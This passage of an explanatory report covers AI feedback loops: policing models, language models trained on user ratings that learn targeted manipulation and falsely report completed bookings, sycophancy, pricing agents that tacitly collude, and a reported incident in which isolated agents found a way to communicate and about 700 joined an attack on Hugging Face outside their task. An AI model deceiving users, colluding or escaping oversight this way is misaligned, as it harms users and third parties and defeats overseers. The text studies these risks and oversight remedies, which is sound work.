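The fraud estimate settles at a moderate level because inspectors check every hostel claim, even if they check more closely in some years. The result can be much more extreme when a system also decides which cases nobody checks.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas. It represents the crime record as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day, the force draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the area of that colour. If the officer sees a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The force learns nothing about the other area that day.

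If a visit to the first area reveals a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the second 11% of the time, the officer's share of visits to the second area approaches 100% in the long run. A fair allocation would be almost even, but each discovery makes another visit to the same area more likely, so the small difference accumulates. If the two crime rates are equal, the allocation settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the force never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

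Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, starting with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the simulation converged to sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate. These simulations don't show where Oakland's police actually went.

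The proposed remedy is to count a smaller share of the incidents police discover in areas they visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the force should discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, the simulated allocation of patrols moved close to the right one. Simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, also improved, although their predictions remained noisy.

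A benefit office could make a similar correction if it recorded each claim's chance of inspection. The office would have to give every group some chance of being inspected, because no weighting can recover information about claims that nobody inspects. The correction also depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate once they arrive, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. The correction would not fix the hostel example, where inspectors reach every claim but search some harder than others.

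### Systems trained on users' reactions

Unlike the fraud and policing models, some systems perform better if they change people's behaviour, because their developers train them to produce a particular reaction. A video service, for example, may offer whatever it predicts a user will click on, and the clicks then affect what it offers next.

According to a summary in AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) model this arrangement as a software agent whose reward depends on what the user does, and they distinguish trading, nudging, coercion and deception as ways for the agent to influence the user. Suppose the benefit system is rewarded whenever a tenant completes a form. It could offer her faster payment for completing it, put the preferred answer first, lock her account until she finishes, or invent a deadline. If the reward counts only completed forms,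 all four methods would look equally successful.

They warn that such systems can create positive feedback loops, in which each reaction encourages more of the same. A service might learn that a user watches late at night, offer her more at that hour, and so strengthen a habit she would rather break. They suggest that negative feedback, which dampens a change, might help.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to manipulate users when trained on their ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations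 of four kinds.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
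| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while still behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It could do this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

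Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. An average over ordinary users can easily miss harm to a few unusual ones. Reading the model's reasoning was no safeguard either, because the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

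The main weakness of this evidence is that other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues also admit that the risky-choice setting was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is in products.

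The booking setting nevertheless resembles a benefit office. A tenant who asks the system to file an appeal can't see whether it did. If it reports that the appeal is in progress, she will probably give it a good rating that day, and she may learn only after the deadline that no appeal was filed.

### Agreement and memory

Learning from approval can, in extreme cases, lead a model to manipulate people. More often it leads to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The usual explanation, that people prefer agreeable answers and so models trained on their preferences become agreeable, looks too simple in light of newer evidence.

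In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreeing with a tenant who has correctly calculated her rent, for example, would not count. In the three collections of human judgments they examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference concerned claims where agreement was appropriate.

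The averages combine very different results, though. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It was slightly negative in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend heavily on who gives it and what they are judging.

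This helps explain a stronger result in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues. Participants who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to try to repair it. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. People in a conflict want to be right, so they may react more like Chatbot Arena's voters than like annotators with nothing at stake. A company that trained on its users' ratings, or on how often they came back, could be rewarding advice that prolonged their conflicts.

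Developers can also introduce sycophancy without training on users' approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that scored its answers on selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Rubrics that emphasised those values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

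Memory can make a model more agreeable without retraining. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models personal-advice questions, with and without information from those conversations. A memory profile, a short summary of the user, was associated with increases in overly agreeable advice of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

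The effect varied by model. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when it had the full conversations but didn't change significantly with a profile, and GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. So part of the effect may come from having a long social exchange in the context, whether or not it contains information about the user.

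Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the model's political explanations reflected the user's views. This mirroring increased only when the model could infer those views accurately. Better memory could therefore increase mirroring, even as it helped the model retain useful details.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect on average across 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversation from a different persona also raised it, while long analytical text with no persona lowered it slightly.

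Both studies compare answers with and without a history. Neither follows the whole loop, in which an agreeable answer makes a user more confident, she expresses that confidence in her next message, and the system stores the message for later. Jain and colleagues mention a press report of a similar case, in which a man became convinced over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. A single case can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

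In a benefit office, the user whose approval matters most may be the officer. Suppose the system's memory records that she is suspicious of self-employed claimants. She would probably find a summary that stresses irregular income perceptive because it matches her expectations. The system would then store her approval as further evidence of what she wants to read.

### How people learn a system's bias

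In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how repeated exposure to a system changes people's judgments. In their first experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was on average more happy or more sad. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

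The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the same task. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. On each later trial, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change theirs. By the last block of trials, they chose "more sad" 61.4% of the time in their first answers, before seeing the model's response to that group of faces.

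People who saw other people's answers didn't drift in this way, partly because those answers were less biased than the model's and partly because participants gave them less weight. Participants changed their minds in about 33% of disagreements with the model, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told participants that the model was a person, the drift was smaller but didn't disappear.

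The model exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% lean towards "more sad", and it reproduced that 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it chose "more sad" every time. Random labels contain nothing else to learn, so always giving the more common answer minimises the errors. If a city's officers often disagree with one another but their past decisions lean slightly against one group, a model trained on those decisions may lean much further.

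Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but their experiment tested only part of one. A bias passed from one group of people to a model, and then from the model to a second group. The researchers didn't retrain the model on the second group's answers, so they inferred the further growth they call a snowball effect. That growth is plausible because both steps they tested increased the bias, but the bias in a real loop could also settle at a stable level, as the fraud estimate does.

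Another experiment used a more realistic system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants more often chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

### Accurate systems can improve judgment

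The same kind of learning can help people. Glickman and Sharot asked participants to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After each estimate, participants decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer, then saw that answer. With an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, the improvement grew with practice and averaged about 3.6 points.

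Participants couldn't have copied the algorithm, because they gave their own estimates first. They seem to have learned by comparing each estimate with the correct answer. An officer could learn the same way by recording her own assessment of a claim before seeing a reliable finding on it.

A biased algorithm moved people's estimates in the direction of its bias about as much as the accurate one improved them, relative to where they started. Yet participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking officers whether the software has affected their judgment would therefore be a poor test.

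Help that arrives before people have tried a task may teach them less. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with an AI tool. Their comments were specific and relevant while they had the tool but became shorter and more generic after the researchers removed it, so the tool had improved their reviews without teaching them to review better on their own.

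### When the overseer's standard moves

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with professionals' values as well as their skills. They hold that personal autonomy requires people to act on their own values. Values can change for good reasons, but a person can't judge whether she endorses a change unless she is able to notice it. They argue that repeated use of an AI system can shift someone's values without her noticing.

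In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased system. Participants made more errors of the kind the system made, and kept making them after the help stopped. Another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. The participants' opinions shifted in the same direction. Only 10% noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

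These experiments were short, and Buijsman and colleagues say they are postulating, rather than measuring, a shift that accumulates over a professional's career. It may not always accumulate, because officers also talk to colleagues, read tribunal rulings and meet tenants, and any of these could correct a drift. But a correction is less likely if everyone in the office uses the same system.

The rules around a system can add to the pressure to follow it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient may be addicted to opioids. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences. A doctor might follow the system out of caution at first, and later come to regard its threshold as good medical practice.

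Oversight is difficult here because the officer's judgment is supposed to be the standard for assessing the system. If she rejects 80 of its 1,000 proposals in the first year and 30 of 1,000 in the third, the system may have improved, or she may have learned something true from it. But her standard may also have moved towards the system's. The city would then have lost some of its protection while its reports showed agreement rising from 92% to 97%. This can happen even if she reads every file carefully, so it is a different problem from approving proposals out of habit.

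Retraining the system on her decisions would make the influence run both ways. Suppose the officer ignores gaps of up to £40 between declared and recorded monthly earnings, while the system flags any gap above £20. Each year, she moves a quarter of the way towards the system's threshold, and retraining moves the system a quarter of the way towards hers. The thresholds are £35 and £25 after one year, £32.50 and £27.50 after two, and eventually converge on £30.

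The officer and the system would then agree on every case. But if £40 was the right threshold, both would be wrong about every tenant with a gap between £30 and £40, and neither could detect the other's mistake. As with the fraud rate, the arrangement is stable because the officer and the system match each other, and nothing in it corrects the errors they share.

The city therefore needs evidence from outside the loop. It could set aside old cases whose outcomes investigators established independently, and have officers judge a few each year without the system. If an officer agrees with the system more often on current claims but does worse on the old cases, her standard has probably moved in the wrong direction.

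Separating the two roles would also help. Buijsman and colleagues cite a breast-screening study in which a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a woman was referred for more tests if either saw signs of cancer. This found more cancers than two radiologists did and took less of the radiologists' time. In a benefit office, acting whenever either the person or the system objected would put more tenants under investigation, so it would be better to stop a payment only if both independently found an overpayment.

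Many tenants who wrongly lose money may never appeal. The city should therefore also investigate a random sample of stopped payments that nobody challenged, using staff who haven't seen the system's assessment or the officer's.

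## How repeated exchange between AI agents changes their behaviour

Feedback loops can form between software systems as well as between systems and people. Suppose two landlords own most of the small flats in part of a city, and each lets a pricing agent set the monthly rent. Even if neither landlord tells their agent to coordinate with the other agent, and neither agent gains new permissions during the year, rents can rise above the competitive level without anyone deciding that they should.

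### Why repetition matters

Each month, each agent sets either a high rent or a low one. The table gives the landlords' profits, with A's first.

| | B sets a high rent | B sets a low rent |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a high rent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sets a low rent | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents meet only once, each earns more by setting a low rent, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other sets a high rent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other sets a low one. Both therefore set low rents, which is better for the tenant, and earn 1 each. If they "cooperated" by keeping rents high, each would earn 3.

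Repetition changes the calculation because each agent can respond to what the other did last month. Suppose both start high, and each will switch to a low rent permanently if the other ever undercuts it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the rent high is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Undercutting earns 5 once and 1 in every later month, which is worth

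5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

High rents are stable if keeping the rent high is worth at least as much as undercutting. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.8, keeping the rent high is worth 15 and undercutting only 9.

The threat is credible because if one agent always sets a low rent, the other does best by doing the same. But permanent low rents are also stable, whatever the value of δ. The derivation shows that two agents could sustain high rents, and leaves open whether they would reach them without a human suggesting them.

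### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied simple learning programs in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products, and each firm's program chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs could see both firms' previous prices but couldn't send each other messages, and they started with no knowledge of the market.

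The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation. Here a situation, *s*, was the last pair of prices, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* and earning profit π, a program updated one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (π + δ × the best *Q* in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest result counts. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. The researchers set δ at 0.95.

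The outcome measure was the profit gain, Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average profit after learning, πᴺ is the profit under one-off competition and πᴹ is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, it was between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell with more competitors, but was still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

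High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained programs might overlook profitable price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what happened when they forced one program to undercut the other. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to roughly their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable overall. Economists call such a response a punishment, and here it came from the programs' two tables alone.

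The programs never adopted the permanent retaliation in the derivation, and learned a more forgiving pattern instead. They sometimes tried prices at random, so permanent retaliation would have trapped them in a price war after the first such trial. Otherwise the results fit the theory well. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could have come from rounding to the nearest available price. Programs with no memory of past prices also ended up close to the competitive level.

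One objection is that training takes a long time. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one decision a minute, or about 70,000 years for rents set monthly. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but note that prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might not behave like the real one.

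The market was also very simple, with two identical firms and unchanging demand. But the result isn't confined to that case. The gain fell only to between 0.70 and 0.80 when demand shifted randomly, and to 0.71 when one firm had much lower costs. The choice of algorithm may matter more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research in which whether prices became competitive could depend on whether a program also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned.

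The same paper cites evidence that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This doesn't show what the software learned, and stations that adopt it may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. But the pattern is what one would expect if the rise came from the interaction between the two stations' software. A regulator who examined the first station's software before the second station adopted any would have found no rise in margins, and margins could then have risen without any change to that software's permissions.

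### Language models as pricing agents

Language models largely remove the objection about training time, because they don't have to learn from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The result also extended to auctions.

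Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. A landlord could therefore raise rents across a district by rewording an instruction in a way no lawyer would object to, and might never learn that the rewording was the cause.

How the agents sustain high prices is less clear than in the Q-learning experiments, where the researchers could inspect every entry in the tables. Fish and colleagues developed ways to analyse the models' behaviour and identified concern about price wars as a contributing factor. That resembles the punishment in Calvano's market, except that a language model may already have learned about price wars from its training text. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the subject of Fish and colleagues' work as high prices that algorithms produce without humans designing them to collude. Calvano's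 standard is stricter because it also requires a scheme of reward and punishment, so the two sets of results aren't evidence for quite the same thing.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose how much of several products to supply ended up splitting the products between them. If two landlords used such agents, one agent might concentrate on studios and the other on family flats. Each rent could then look reasonable for its type, and the landlords would have few flats of the same kind whose rents could be compared.

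Most of these experiments are simulations, as is *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which studies different language models together in Calvano's market. Markets that mix models are more realistic, since two landlords will often buy their agents from different suppliers.

### Conventions and biases that no single agent has

Groups of agents can settle on a common practice even when no money is at stake. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter each from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included its last five interactions but didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

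The agents had an incentive to match whichever partner they met, but none to create a common standard. Even so, the agents in every population converged on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by about the fifteenth round. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents settled on some letters far more often than others. With just two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time, so testing it only before it interacted would have missed the bias. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. After failing to match first with M and then with Q, it returned to M in 85% of cases. After failing first with Q and then with M, it returned to Q in only 45%. As more agents used M, matches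 on M became more common, which increased M's lead.

Suppose the benefit office runs an agent in each of 24 districts, and the agents pass files to one another. They need a common label for a claim with a missing payslip, and either "incomplete" or "suspect" would work. An auditor who tests one agent with an empty memory might find that it uses each label half the time. Six months later, the agents in every district might use "suspect", and officers would read the tenant's file with suspicion.

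Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always used the rival letter, to find out how many it took to overturn an established convention. Comparable experiments with people suggest it takes about 25% of the group. Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. A city could replace a bad convention by adding a few agents that always write "incomplete". An outsider with access to one agent might be able to use the same method to replace a good convention with a bad one.

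The evidence has limits. The conventions were meaningless letters, whereas a word such as "suspect" carries associations that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Partners met at random, every agent in a group ran on the same model, and the models were several generations old by 2026. The thresholds therefore can't be applied to a real office. But one example is enough to show that testing agents separately can miss a bias that appears when they interact.

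### A case outside the laboratory

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because it might help the group.

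The incident doesn't isolate the effect of exchange as well as the pricing experiments do, because the agents also gained access that nobody had given them. But it shows that exchange between agents can matter a great deal outside a game, since METR concluded that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even by running for a very long time.

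### Reviewing agents one at a time

Most software checks examine one system at a time. In the landlords' case, that would mean reading each agent's instructions, permissions and decision log. Every decision in the log might be sensible for the landlord, because leaving the rent high is more profitable once the other agent responds to price cuts. Calvano and colleagues detected the pattern by running both programs together and interfering with one of them. A competition authority might be able to demand that test, but neither landlord could run it without the other's software.

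METR reconstructed events in July largely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An investigator can learn little from a request for help in one agent's transcript without knowing which agent answered it and what that agent did next.

Miehling and colleagues argue that AI development focuses too much on individual models and so underestimates both the abilities and the risks of systems built from several agents. Their position paper proposes mechanisms but does not measure how often they operate. Ashery and colleagues conclude more specifically from their experiments that developers must test for bias in groups of models as well as in individual ones.

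Group tests are harder to design than individual ones. With 24 agents there are 276 possible pairs, and the order in which they meet and what each remembers add more combinations. The city can't try them all, but it can run the whole group on invented claims for a simulated six months and compare the labels and outcomes at the end with those at the start.

### Responsibility across several operators

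That kind of test is possible because the city controls all 24 agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules, and each controls only its own part. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure with no central authority.

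The July incident belongs mostly to the first tier, at least on the attacking side, because one developer ran all the agents. Hugging Face could cut off access to its own systems but couldn't stop the agents. A benefit office that exchanges data with employers and landlords would probably be in the second tier.

Suppose the city's agent asks the landlord's agent to confirm the tenant's rent. The landlord's agent has kept notes on which replies close a query fastest, so it sends the basic rent without the service charge. The city's agent finds that this is £45 less than the tenant declared and asks the tenant's employer's agent for more records, but that agent answers only on the first of the month. The deadline passes before then, and the city's agent stops the payment for lack of evidence.

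No agent exceeded its permissions, and each operator's log shows its own agent behaving reasonably. Tracing the decision to a responsible person would require all three logs, and the tenant has no quick way to demand any of them. The fairest arrangement is for the city to be accountable to the tenant for the whole decision, because only the city can stop or restore the payment. The city can then work out with the landlord and the employer whose agent should change.

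The case of rents is harder, because no single operator makes the decision that harms the tenant. If only one landlord had used a pricing agent, rents might have stayed where they were, as margins did at the German petrol stations. Each landlord can point out that the other's agent was equally necessary for the increase. Competition law may not help much either. Calvano and colleagues note that it typically targets explicit agreements, and these landlords never made one.

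Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and describe the gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they do not recommend policy. For pricing agents, a regulator could reasonably require everyone who uses one in a concentrated market to meet certain duties, such as keeping the software available for joint testing, without having to prove which user caused a price increase.

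### Agents that check one another

Exchange between agents can also reduce errors. A second agent could compare every proposed stop with the original payslips, at a volume no group of officers could manage. In METR's investigation, for example, the team had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, and considered the work completely infeasible in the time available without such help.

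The reviewing agents were fast but unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, a reviewing agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another agent to look again, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the action.

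GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR found no specific case of a reviewing agent lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Even without deception, a reviewer that uses the same model as the agents it reviews may share their blind spots.

For example, suppose the benefit system proposes 1,000 stops and 50 are wrong. A reviewer that independently catches 80% of errors leaves 10. But if 30 of the 50 come from misreading five-week payslips, and the reviewer misreads them the same way, it misses all 30. It catches 16 of the other 20, so 34 wrong stops remain. A reviewer built on a different model might share fewer of the system's errors, and one that also obtained the records directly from the employer would share fewer still.

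Repetition could weaken a check in another way if two agents review each other's proposals and the city rewards each for the faults it finds and for its own proposals that pass. In any single exchange, each agent scores higher by being strict, but both score higher if both are lenient than if both are strict, as in the landlords' dilemma. If they remember past reviews, leniency might become stable. No experiment described above tested reviewers, so this is only a possibility. The city can easily guard against it by making reviews run in one direction and by hiding from the reviewer how its own work has fared. Clearing the reviewer's memory would also help, but the reviewer would lose anything useful it had learned about common mistakes.

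A check also serves whatever aim the checking agents have. During the July incident, agents developed their own holds and vetoes to keep one another from interfering with shared work. Sometimes this worked well, as when one agent announced its plan and waited for objections, but another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Even when the agents followed these rules carefully, they were protecting the group's project, which nobody at OpenAI had authorised. In the benefit office, a second agent's approval would protect the tenant only if the city had assigned that agent to find reasons to continue her payment.

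## What meaningful human control requires

A city could assign a second agent to look for reasons to continue a tenant's payment, but it would still need to know whether people controlled the arrangement as a whole. The number of officers involved doesn't show this, because an officer can approve every decision to stop a payment without influencing any of them. Such an officer lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and that it still has no universally accepted definition.

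*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents an influential theory that sets two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands it and recognises their responsibility for it.

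Both conditions adapt a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so the process doesn't respond to a reason the person recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else implanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to the whole process, including the machine.

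### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The idea comes from Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something requires that a person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It was accurate on its photographs, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, not tracking the difference between the animals. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

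The benefit system could make the same kind of mistake. The city stops a payment because the tenant is receiving money she isn't entitled to. If the model flags her because she lives in a hostel, it may often be right, but it isn't responding to the city's reason. The city could test this by changing her address in a copy of the file and leaving her earnings alone, which shouldn't affect the result. It could then add proof that her payslips cover five weeks instead of four, which should affect it.

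The relevant reasons may be those of designers, lawmakers or others rather than those of the person operating the system. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules even if its passenger would like to speed, and a benefit system should apply the entitlement rules even if a particular officer distrusts self-employed claimants.

Engineers can also improve tracking without improving the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The city could similarly ask employers to state the pay period in a standard form, so that the system never has to work out how many weeks a payslip covers.

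### Tracing

Philosophers already use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. He may be unable to control the car by the time of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people and machines. A pilot may have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency that lasts a fraction of a second. Her responsibility then depends on whether she checked beforehand that the system would let her do her job. She also relies on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility may lie with one of them instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

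A system meets the condition only if at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The condition isn't met if one person understands the system and a different person accepts the responsibility.

That failure could easily happen in the benefit office. The supplier's engineer knows that the model misreads five-week payslips, but he assumes that the city's officers check them. The officer knows that she answers for each decision, but she assumes that the model reads payslips correctly. Neither has been careless, given what they assumed, but nobody meets the condition.

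### The button and the absent operator

Suppose an officer sees a high score and a button marked "confirm". She has half a minute per case and can't open the payslips. Pressing the button stops the payment, so she is a cause of the outcome. But she would have pressed it even if the payslips had cleared the tenant, so her presence doesn't make the system respond to the reason that matters most. If she also doesn't know what the score leaves out, the decision can't be traced to any understanding of hers.

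A system can also act alone and remain under human control. A simple program might raise each tenant's benefit every April to match a new official rate. No officer looks at the individual payments, but officials chose the rule, they know what the program does, and a different rate would have produced different payments. Having an officer approve each increase would add hardly any human control.

Writers on weapons disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a weapon from a distance and ahead of time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule that requires a commander to understand the weapon doesn't ensure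 that she does. She would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how well it resists tampering, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

### Four properties to design for

The two conditions don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derived four more practical properties from them:

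- **A moral operating domain.** Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to, and the system stays within those limits.
- **Compatible representations.** People and software have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities.
- **Ability and authority.** People have enough of both to act on the responsibility they carry.
- **Explicit links.** People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible, and others can later connect an outcome to those decisions.

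One example is a system that scores recorded job interviews by relating candidates' expressions, words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark, and software lists the candidates who pass. Neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the system calculated the scores. The employer has the authority to hire anyone, but a manager who merely signs the list has little ability to use that authority. The system's measure of "creativity" may also differ from what the manager means by the word, and nobody could tell that from the list.

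Under the third property, responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. If the city blames a benefit officer for wrongly stopped benefits but she can't delay a stop, she has more responsibility than authority. If she can delay a stop but can't see the evidence, she has more authority than ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that an organisation can move responsibility to whoever already has the controls. The city could also give the officer the access and time she lacks. The mismatch would remain if the city kept her name on the form and changed nothing else.

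Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each property is a matter of degree. They leave open how much of each is enough, and think that deciding this requires a close study of the particular setting.

### Control over a whole course of action

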